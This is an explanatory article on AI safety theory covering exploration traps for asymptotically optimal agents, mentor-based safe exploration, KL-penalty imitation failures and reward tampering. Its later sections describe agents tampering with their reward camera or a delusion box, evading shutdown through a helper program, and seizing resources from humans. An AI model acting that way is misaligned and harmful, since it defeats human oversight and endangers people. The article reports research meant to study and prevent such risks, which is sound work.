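If a day lasts 1,000 steps, the robot passes the bridge on 0.1% of them. In a world where the next crossing leads to a reward of 1 forever, a robot that had stopped crossing would be about 1/2 below the best value each time it passed the bridge. Its average gap would stay at 0.0005 or more instead of shrinking to zero, so a weakly optimal robot must keep crossing too. A robot with a fixed horizon could ignore the bridge if it appeared only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because the average gap would still shrink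 to zero.

This version applies to BayesExp. The conclusion also holds for Thompson sampling, which is optimal in mean, because a gap on a fixed share of steps keeps the expected gap from shrinking to zero.

### The theorem gives no dates

Infinitely many tries can be spread over a very long time. If the robot crosses on day $d$ with probability $1/d$, it will have made about 14 crossings after a million days, with about an 87% chance of still being in service. Its chance of destruction reaches 50% only after about $10^{30}$ days. On this schedule, the theorem has no practical importance for a robot with one bridge.

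The time to destruction depends heavily on the number of dangers. With ten such bridges, each crossed on the same schedule, the robot reaches a 50% chance of destruction after about 570 days. The lemma applies to every computable plan, so an agent in a complicated world would have many dangerous things to try. However, the proof does not give a date for any particular agent's destruction.

Asymptotic optimality also doesn't guarantee optimal behaviour by any particular time. Leike and colleagues think that finite-time guarantees are probably impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions. A designer who dismisses the danger because it lies in the distant future should therefore also give little weight to eventual optimal behaviour.

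### Incapacity or safety?

An agent that can no longer destroy itself is not necessarily worse off. The robot loses nothing when someone removes the bridge, because the bridge never led to anything useful. Cohen and colleagues agree that it would be odd to call a chess program "incapacitated" because it cannot destroy itself.

The argument concerns advanced agents in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot. An agent that can drive, handle chemicals or operate machinery will usually have some plan with a fixed chance of destroying itself. Blocking every such plan would probably mean taking away most of these abilities. Mental hospitals, for example, sometimes have to take away even pens, because a patient could use one for self-harm.

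This is a plausible claim about powerful agents, but it isn't part of the proof. Reliable safeguards could also make destruction inaccessible while leaving the agent useful. But a safeguard that fails once in a billion tries only delays the disaster. The risks of all future tries have to add up to a finite total, as they do for the bridge that engineers keep strengthening.

### Is the guarantee worth having?

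Several researchers had already doubted that asymptotic optimality is a good goal. Leike and colleagues point out that it gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and requires the agent to explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure". Aslanides, citing Leike's thesis, adds that in uncertain environments with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The 2020 theorem gives a general proof of the danger these researchers described.

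The theorem also affects research on safe exploration, the study of how agents can learn without serious accidents. One method is to take only actions that probably allow a return to the current state. An agent that does this would never find a reward behind a one-way door, so it is not asymptotically optimal and the theorem does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers need to work out which guarantees they want.

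Another response is to require good behaviour in fewer worlds. In the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter objects that we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so we can do well without such exhaustive exploration. The lemma does depend on worlds that change after a particular number of tries. If the robot could rule them out, it might learn what the bridge leads to after a few crossings, and could then stop.

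Cohen replies that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us to either forgo some knowledge or destroy ourselves. Ruling out sudden changes reduces the number of tries needed, but it doesn't help when the first try is fatal. If one of 1,000 unknown chemicals would destroy the robot on contact and another might double its reward, testing each of them even once would destroy the robot.

### Why AIXI escapes, and what it gives up

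Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the lemma doesn't apply to it. AIXI crosses the bridge only if it expects to gain by crossing.

Suppose the world in which the next crossing leads to a reward of 1 forever takes a program 20 bits longer than the ordinary world's. AIXI then gives that world a probability of about one in a million. The bridge is 10,000 times as likely to break, and breaking would lose as much value as success would gain, so AIXI stays at the depot, however patient it is. But an asymptotically optimal robot must eventually cross again, however unlikely the reward is.

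An agent that stops testing can also keep its total risk below 1. If AIXI crossed the bridge ten times early in its life and then stopped, its chance of being destroyed there would be 9.6%.

AIXI doesn't try everything, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. It isn't necessarily safe either. If its prior gave an untried bridge a 60% chance of leading to a reward of 1 forever and a 40% chance of breaking, it would cross at once.

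In the online discussion, one reader asks why the paper doesn't recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answers that we can say little in general about how much a Bayes-optimal agent will explore or learn, because almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. A Bayes-optimal agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right balance.

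### Worlds where every mistake can be undone

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Usually the assumption is ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other. The theorem is no cause for concern in such a world, because permanent destruction is inaccessible from the start and trying everything does only temporary harm.

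*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes other forms of the assumption. Some researchers return the agent to its starting state at regular intervals. Others judge it only from its current position, as in asymptotic optimality, so a robot lying at the bottom of the ravine counts as a success even though it loses 1/2 at every step compared with a robot that stayed at the depot. Plaut and colleagues consider such standards unsuitable for high-stakes uses, since a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

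Researchers already knew that agents designed to have sublinear regret in ergodic worlds fall into traps when traps exist. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard because it disregards all past mistakes. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider it a more substantial result that meeting even this standard leads to an agent's destruction or incapacity.

They conclude that their theorem partly justifies assuming ergodicity, because it shows how poor an agent's prospects are without it. But they conclude that it also casts doubt on applying methods that rely on this assumption to the real world. An algorithm that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape, but one that wrongly assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically, because the assumption rules out catastrophes.

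In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) finds a related problem in a model where losses can be arbitrarily large and the agent can decline to act. An algorithm that always explores in the first round, whatever situation it faces, can have infinite expected regret. When every situation is very different from anything the agent knows, the agent has no safe way to explore.

A designer could also try to make the assumption true for a while. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. By the time the protection ends, the child should know enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. An asymptotically optimal agent would not benefit in the same way because, by the lemma, it would still have to keep trying everything afterwards, however much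 it had learned.

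## Exploration left to a mentor, and pessimistic agents

The paper that proves an agent can't safely try everything also proposes an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor may be a person or an existing policy that the designers trust. On exploratory steps, the mentor picks the action and Mentee learns from the result. On all other steps, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would.

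### When Mentee defers to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues give Mentee two posteriors, one over all computable environments and one over the policies the mentor might be following. Mentee updates its beliefs about the mentor only after steps on which the mentor chose the action. Both priors have finite entropy.

Before each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn from sessions of mentorship of every length. In the two-button example, suppose the agent has pressed left once, so it assigns probability 1/3 to the world in which right gives a reward of 1. It also thinks the mentor is equally likely to always press left or always press right. One step of mentorship would reveal which, a gain of 1 bit. If the mentor pressed right, the result would also reveal which world the agent is in and provide another 0.92 bits. The expected gain is therefore 1 + 0.92/2 = 1.46 bits.

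The probability that Mentee defers at step $t$ is

$$p_t = \sum_{m \ge 1} c_m \sum_{k < m,\; k \le t} \min\left(1,\; \eta\, G_{m,k}/m\right), \qquad c_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from an $m$-step session starting then. The weights $c_m$ sum to at most 1 over all $m$ and $k$, so $p_t$ is a proper probability. Counting sessions that could have started earlier makes Mentee more likely to continue a session it has begun. The designer chooses the constant $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the one-step session in the example adds 7.3 percentage points to the chance of deferring.

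The rule closely resembles Inq's, but Inq looks for the most informative plan it can find, however dangerous, while Mentee considers only what it would learn from the mentor's likely actions. (BoMAI, a short-sighted agent from the same line of research, also explores by deferring.)

### Mentee's two guarantees

Both theorems require a bounded effective horizon, which geometric discounting provides. The first theorem is that the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor shrinks to zero. It follows from the same finite-information argument as for Inq, because Mentee's priors have finite entropy.

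The second theorem is that Mentee's value eventually comes at least as close as we like to the mentor's value, or exceeds it:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\, \left[ V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \right] \ge 0$$

Here $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ is the mentor's. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn. It also accurately predicts the results of its own policy, by the same convergence theorem that applies to AIXI. If its own policy kept earning less than the mentor's, Mentee would detect this and switch.

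An agent that always deferred would match the mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, because Mentee can combine what it has learned into a better policy.

### A maze with permanent traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in AIXIjs on a 10 × 10 grid. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and had a 75% chance of giving a reward of 1 at each step. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, where the agent would lose 30 points per step forever. One step in a trap therefore cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser.

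The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor was equally likely to pick any of certain directions out of the four, but didn't know which directions those were. That gives 15 possibilities per cell and $15^{100}$ possible mentors, but Mentee could update its beliefs about each cell separately.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. After the mentor had led Mentee away from a dispenser, Mentee took a while to return, which the researchers attribute partly to the planner.

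The published results come from a single random seed, although the researchers report similar results with several others. The agents planned only six steps ahead, using 1,200 simulated futures per move. The mentor knew about the traps, a large advantage that the rival agents didn't have, so the comparison mainly measures how useful such a mentor is. Beating the mentor was not difficult, since it didn't try to collect reward.

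The maze also made it easy to exploit safely. Mentee initially assigned equal probability to each cell being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Since it could lose 30 per step, it had a strong reason to avoid cells it knew nothing about. The result might differ in an environment where the agent starts out too optimistic about the unknown.

### Why safe exploration doesn't make exploitation safe

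Mentee can also run tests of its own while exploiting. Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 1/2. Mentee assigns 60% probability to a world in which the right button always gives 1, and 40% to a world in which pressing right once leads to zero reward forever. The second world is the true one, and the mentor, who knows this, always presses left.

After a few sessions, Mentee is nearly sure that the mentor always presses left, so it has little reason to defer. It still assigns a 60% probability to right being the better button, because pressing left gives the same results in both worlds. Pressing right has an expected value of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for left. The first time Mentee acts for itself, it presses right and falls into the trap.

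Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it doesn't take the mentor's behaviour as a warning, though a person might have. The mentor's choices change its beliefs about the mentor, but only percepts change its beliefs about the environment.

The second theorem still holds after this disaster, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from the same position, and a mentor in the trap would get nothing either. Cohen and colleagues accept that Mentee is not safe overall. They claim only that its exploration is as safe as the mentor. They warn that poor generalisation could still lead it to destroy itself while exploiting.

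### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change how the agent exploits. Their pessimistic agent ranks environments by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their total weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then picks the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these environments:

$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

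Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ is the set of environments the agent has kept at step $t$. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ is "95% pessimistic". In the example above, such an agent keeps both worlds. Pressing right is worth 0 in the worse world and pressing left is worth 1/2 in both, so the agent presses left.

If the agent gave the trap only a 3% probability, a 95% pessimist would drop the world with the trap from its set and press right, while a 99% pessimist would keep that world and press left. The agent never weighs the two outcomes against each other, so even an improbable world can rule out a plan if it is in the set.

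Such an agent would rarely test anything, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it samples one environment and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that environment. It defers to the mentor if this reward is higher than its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero, meaning that every plan might end in disaster.

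The 99% pessimist has a worst-case value of 0.5. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the mentor always presses right, then with probability 0.1 × 0.97 it draws a mentor who presses right and a world where this gives a reward of 1. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it is below 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the agent defers on about 2.4% of steps. If the mentor then presses left, the agent rules out the model in which the mentor always presses right, and stops deferring.

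Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor from its current position, and its probability of deferring shrinks to zero.

### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result that Mentee lacks. Take any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program can recognise from the history and the chosen action, within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by an action of its own is at least

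$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant $c_E$ is the weight, relative to $\mu$, of an environment that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever.

In the proof, this second world keeps the pessimistic agent from doing something irreversible, much as the punishing world in a dogmatic prior keeps AIXI from learning. Until $E$ happens, the two worlds make identical predictions, so their relative weight doesn't change. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second world stays in the agent's set, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers.

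Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even recognise it when it happens. A designer who trusts the mentor never to cause a catastrophe can conclude that the agent probably won't cause one either. A sufficiently pessimistic agent also probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take.

The event must be a property of the action. If the robot's rope bridge has a 1% chance of breaking, the relevant event is "stepping onto a bridge that might break". If we instead chose "the bridge has broken", every action after the fall would count as causing the event. The theorem would still be true, but the agent would defer to the mentor only after it had fallen.

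### What more pessimism costs

The required threshold $\beta$ can be very close to 1. Suppose the prior weights programs by length, the punishing world takes 10 more bits to describe than the true one, so that $c_E$ is 1/1,024, and $w(\mu)$ is 1/2. To be 99% sure that the agent never causes the event, the designer needs a $\beta$ of about 0.999995. At $\beta = 0.99$ the bound is below zero, so it is useless. Each extra bit in the description of the event halves the permitted gap between $\beta$ and 1.

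A weight of 1/2 for the true environment is optimistic. If $\mu$ had a 20-bit description and a weight of one in a million, the gap would have to be about 500,000 times smaller. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take every action for a long initial period, then using the resulting posterior as the new prior.

The theorem also applies equally to bad events and good ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid a catastrophe with a 10-bit description will probably also avoid causing any other new event as easy to describe, such as the first use of a better surgical technique. The mentor would have to use the technique first. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

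The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and an action that gives 1/2, then for any $\beta$ below 1, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. They argue informally that a 99% pessimist could do much better than a human mentor, because people often fail to use patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. They leave that claim to be tested, and the agent is intractable except with very simple classes of environments.

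### Delegative reinforcement learning

Mentee and the pessimistic agent are evaluated only from the situation they have already reached. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, measures regret from the start, so falling into a trap counts as a large loss. But the setting is much narrower, with finitely many hypotheses about a world with finitely many states and actions.

The mentor must never take an action that enters a trap, and in every state it must have more than some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a world and a mentor who meets these conditions in that world.

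The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. If not, the agent asks the mentor to act. The agent also permanently discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold.

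In the two-button trap, this agent would learn from the mentor's choices, which Mentee ignores. A mentor who meets the conditions never presses right if right is a trap, but must press it some of the time if right is best. So each time the mentor presses left, the agent becomes more confident that right is a trap, and it won't press right while it still considers a trap plausible.

Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, as a share of the total possible value, is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. The number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $1/(1-\gamma)$ rises from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, the bound on regret falls to a tenth of its value and the number of delegations rises only tenfold.

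This agent can approach the best possible reward even if the mentor usually performs badly. But the bound on regret grows with the number of hypotheses $N$ at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by at least 1,000. The designer must also set the agent's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Bayesian agents need a prior that includes the true world and a posterior they can calculate. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace these requirements with an assumption they call local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is probably safe in a similar one, and the difference in risk is at most proportional to the distance between the situations. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for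 much the same response as a 3.1 mm spot.

Their agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. This is far stricter than requiring a high average chance, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe, because the mentor's policy may be too irregular to predict. But if the policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, then as the available time grows, the agent's risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

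*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this to reward. In Plaut and colleagues' setting, the agent's actions determine which situations it meets later, and there can be infinitely many situations. The agent predicts what the mentor would do. It follows the prediction if the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks for help. Its expected total reward is then close to what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that fell into a trap the mentor avoided would not meet this standard.

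This agent never uses its own rewards, so it cannot deliberately improve on the mentor. It also needs a lot of help when situations vary in many ways. With $n$ dimensions, both regret and requests for help may grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, for a million steps that is about 3% of the steps in one dimension and 53% in ten. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

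### Staying close to an imitation of the mentor

Another safeguard lets the agent pursue reward but penalises it for departing from a model that imitates trusted people. Developers commonly train language models this way, using the KL divergence as the penalty. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this safeguard can fail if the imitator is a Bayesian learner.

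The problem again comes from two hypotheses that agree on all the data so far. One describes how the trusted people really behave. The other predicts the same behavior until some simple, unprecedented event, and then predicts that the people will pursue maximum reward by any means. If the switch takes 30 bits to describe, the imitator gives the second hypothesis about a billionth of the weight of the first. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue maximum reward for a total penalty of only about 30 bits over its whole life. More data from the same people would not rule this out, because new kinds of simple events keep occurring.

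The researchers propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, changing the principle from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". This imitator is intractable too, so they could not test it.

### What the mentor has to provide

| Agent | Worlds it covers | What the mentor must be like | Reward in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | All computable worlds | Has a policy among the agent's hypotheses | At least the mentor's, from the agent's current position |
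| Pessimistic agent | Any countable class that includes the true world | Has a policy among the agent's hypotheses | At least the mentor's, from the agent's current position |
| Kosoy's agent | Finitely many, each with finitely many states | Avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally, in every state | Close to the best possible from the start |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Infinitely many states, with local generalisation | Has a policy from a known, learnable class | Close to the mentor's from the start |

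The first two reward guarantees hold even if the mentor is reckless, but then there is no point in leaving exploration to the mentor. For safety, all four agents depend on a mentor who doesn't cause the disaster the designers fear.

The mentor doesn't have to recognise danger in the agent's plans. In some other designs, a person watches the agent and blocks bad actions, which interferes less with an agent that is doing well. Cohen and colleagues prefer to rely on what the mentor does, because some dangerous plans are so complicated or unfamiliar that a person would neither carry them out nor see the danger in them.

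A mentor also has to be available whenever the agent asks, and to act well in situations the agent has created. For example, a pilot who flies safely may not know how to recover from a manoeuvre that no pilot would have attempted. Kosoy's conditions cover this case by requiring good behaviour in every state, but no real person could meet that requirement.

If many agents are in use, there may not be enough mentors. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing, which always gives a reward of 0. Their agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. It acts only within a trusted region around those situations, and stops acting in any part of the region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. When situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret shrinks to zero. But the method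 requires doing nothing to be safe, as it might be for a surgical robot before the first incision but not halfway through an operation.

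## Testing what the reward depends on

An agent can test where its reward comes from as well as how to earn more of it. In a 2022 article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that a sufficiently capable agent would run such a test, and that the result would make the agent dangerous.

### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people want, so any remaining problem comes from how the reward reaches the agent.

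Two hypotheses fit all the past data. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera records. The agent can tell them apart by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the lens while the box shows 0.6. The box hypothesis then predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the box hypothesis.

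From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera sees. It does best if a paper with a 1 on it stays in front of the lens forever, so it has a reason to guard against anything that might damage the camera or remove the paper. Cohen and Hutter mention asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. More energy can always reduce these risks a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, people would have none left to live on.

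An agent that never doubted the box hypothesis would try to raise the number on the box, which by assumption means improving the world. AIXI also considers the possibility that the box hypothesis is false. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that AIXI would probably come to believe that its reward depends on something like which key someone presses on a certain computer, because that is true. It would then take control of the key if it could.

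The argument has four premises:

1. Both hypotheses have substantial weight in the agent's beliefs.
2. The agent tests between them when testing is cheap.
3. The agent can interfere with what the camera sees.
4. The agent can outcompete the people who try to stop it.

A longer paper by Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne divides these into six assumptions. Cohen defends all six in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

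### A prior that favours the box

In some settings, the prior gives the intended hypothesis nearly all the weight. Cohen describes one in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A chess program could explain its rewards by the short hypothesis that they come from winning at chess. The alternative hypothesis has to describe Earth, a computer that simulates the game, and a reward that depends on what this computer records. This hypothesis is so much longer that a rational agent would not spend any time testing it.

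How much longer can the camera hypothesis be before the agent ignores it? Suppose the box always shows 0.6, preparing the paper takes 10 steps without reward, and the agent could then keep a 1 in front of the lens forever. If $p$ is the probability of the camera hypothesis and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the test is worthwhile when

$$\gamma^{10}\left[\,p + 0.6\,(1-p)\right] > 0.6$$

With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent runs the test only if $p$ is above about 1.5%, which means the camera hypothesis can be at most 6 bits longer than the box hypothesis. With 0.999999, the limit is 16 bits. With 0.9, the agent never runs the test, because it loses more in those ten steps than it could gain afterwards.

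Cohen replies that an agent doing useful work in the real world needs a detailed model of cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little to the model's length. The essay also compares ignoring this hypothesis to dogmatism, which tends to make a reasoner less competent in general. That comparison is less convincing, since a designer might bias the agent against only one kind of hypothesis.

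One of the podcast's hosts suggests creating such a bias during training. The operators could hold up the paper themselves and press a button to tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen points out that the camera hypothesis would still fit the evidence with a small change, which is that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Many such changes might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this could work.

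### When the test is cheap

The second premise follows from the value of information, for an agent that plans well and looks far ahead. Cohen and Hutter add the condition that the agent can run the test without risking much reward. Suppose, for example, that preparing the paper takes no time, but there is a 10% chance that someone sees it and shuts the agent down for good. The test is then worth running only if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 1/6, however patient it is.

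Cohen expects a very capable agent to find a test that sacrifices less reward, and argues that anyone who disagrees has to rule out every such test. The agent might also learn the answer without a test. If a smudge on the lens makes the program read 0.6 as 0.8, the resulting reward refutes the box hypothesis, just as the test with the piece of paper would.

Some agents don't satisfy this premise. AIXI with a dogmatic prior may never run the test, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent may avoid the test because it would lead to low reward in some plausible world. An agent that stops learning before its developers deploy it can't use the result. Cohen doubts that many developers will give up something as useful as continual learning without a good reason.

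### Interfering and winning

People could easily remove a sheet of paper, and Cohen agrees that minor tampering would be a poor plan because they would notice and switch the agent off. Tampering maximises long-term reward only if the agent can also gain enough power to stop them. The same applies if the agent changes a number in its own memory, since it would still have to protect the computer from people.

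Cohen supports the third premise by arguing that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. This is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't apply to agents whose influence the designers can strictly limit. An off switch may not be a strict enough limit, because if the agent has already started a second program to protect the camera, that program keeps running after someone switches the agent off.

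The fourth premise is close to a definition, because Cohen applies the argument only to AI capable enough to take over the world. Cohen does not expect human-level AI to pose this danger by itself, and thinks it possible, though not likely, that sufficiently advanced AI is 80 years away.

Cohen argues that if other AI systems guard the camera and also seek reward, the agent can offer to secure maximal reward for them too, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument doesn't cover guards for which one of the first three premises fails.

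The conclusion that the agent would take all the energy also depends on the agent facing almost no risk of defeat. Suppose more energy would raise its chance of keeping the maximal reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, a gain of less than one in a million. If fighting people for that energy carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of defeat, the agent would do better not to fight, unless those people were a greater threat. An agent that had already overpowered everyone would not face this risk.

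Cohen's essay estimates at least a 39% chance that AI eventually causes an existential catastrophe, if developers deploy human-level AI by 2070. The estimate uses deliberately optimistic figures for each way of avoiding a catastrophe. For example, it allows a 10% chance that, for every dangerously advanced agent whose developers aren't trying to avoid the six assumptions, at least one assumption fails anyway. These figures are personal judgements, and the total depends heavily on them.

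### Whether trained systems pursue reward

All four premises concern an agent that is trying to get reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner questions whether training produces such agents. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. A system rewarded for eating pizza is a reward optimizer only if it would give up the pizza for the reward.

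Turner argues that reward shapes a system during training without necessarily becoming its goal. For example, a system rewarded for getting pizza may want the pizza rather than the reward. In 2023, Turner added a note to the essay limiting its argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the environment. The argument therefore doesn't cover AIXI, whose action rule explicitly maximises predicted reward.

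Cohen replies with an example in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can't know in advance what counts as success, so it has to treat the score as evidence and work out what raises it. Cohen regards this as deliberately pursuing reward, and expects an agent that has learned this strategy in games to try it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

The example gives good reason to think that a very capable agent must be able to pursue a score. It is less clear that such an agent would value the score above everything else, since a person can play to win and still care about other things.

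Turner also takes people as evidence about trained systems, because most people don't try to maximise the reward signals in their own brains. Cohen objects that people have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, which reward learning did not create.

In the interview, one of the hosts similarly points out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't pursue that goal directly. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to events that have happened. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent to have affected human instincts much. A training algorithm with a model of the world could prepare a system for such situations by simulating them.

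### Four agents with a delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau examined an agent that already knows it can control what it perceives. They imagined a device called the delusion box, which every observation from the outside world passes through before it reaches the agent. The agent writes the program that the box runs, so it can replace any observation with another. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

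Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different goals.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | A high reward at every step | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal seeker | Observations that satisfy a fixed goal, as soon as possible | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction seeker | To predict each observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
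| Knowledge seeker | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Does not use it consistently |

The reward seeker doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it gives the box a probability $P$, using it is worth at least $P$. If it would earn an average reward of $\bar r$ without using the box, then not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent could earn the maximum in worlds that have no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

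$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.6, that is about 71%.

The goal seeker values success half as much for each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes 10 steps and faking it takes 3, the agent will fake it once it gives the box a probability above 1/128. The prediction seeker uses the box to avoid mistakes. It could make about 100 wrong predictions in an outside world with a 100-bit description, but it can easily predict a sequence it has programmed itself.

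The knowledge seeker avoids constant use of the box for the same reason. It already knows what its own program does, so it can't learn anything new about the outside world from the output. To rule out more hypotheses, it has to let real observations through. Of the four agents, only the knowledge seeker has a goal that requires continued contact with the world, so only it behaves as its designers intended.

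Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments. Their argument about the knowledge seeker covers only the ideal agent that knows the true environment. Their hypotheses are also deterministic, so the problem of agents watching random noise does not arise.

The reward seeker can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, while the goal and prediction seekers have to give up accurate observations to fake success. Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the ideal reward seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because the box lets it get a reward of 1 at every step as long as it survives. This agrees with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion that an agent in control of its reward would devote itself to protecting that control.

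### Judging plans by the current reward function

One response is to let the agent calculate its own rewards, using a reward function that its designers have written or trained. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The agent may change the function, or it may feed the function false inputs.

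To prevent the agent from changing the function, they use a principle that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At step $k$, the agent judges every simulated future by the reward function it has at that moment:

$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function's settings at that step. An agent that follows the standard rule can gain by changing $\Theta_t$ to something easier to satisfy. Under the other rule, the calculation doesn't use later settings, so changing them doesn't directly raise the score.

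Two earlier papers use the same idea. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents that judge the future by their future goals "hedonistic" and contrasts them with two kinds that judge it by their current goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not modify its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its current standards.

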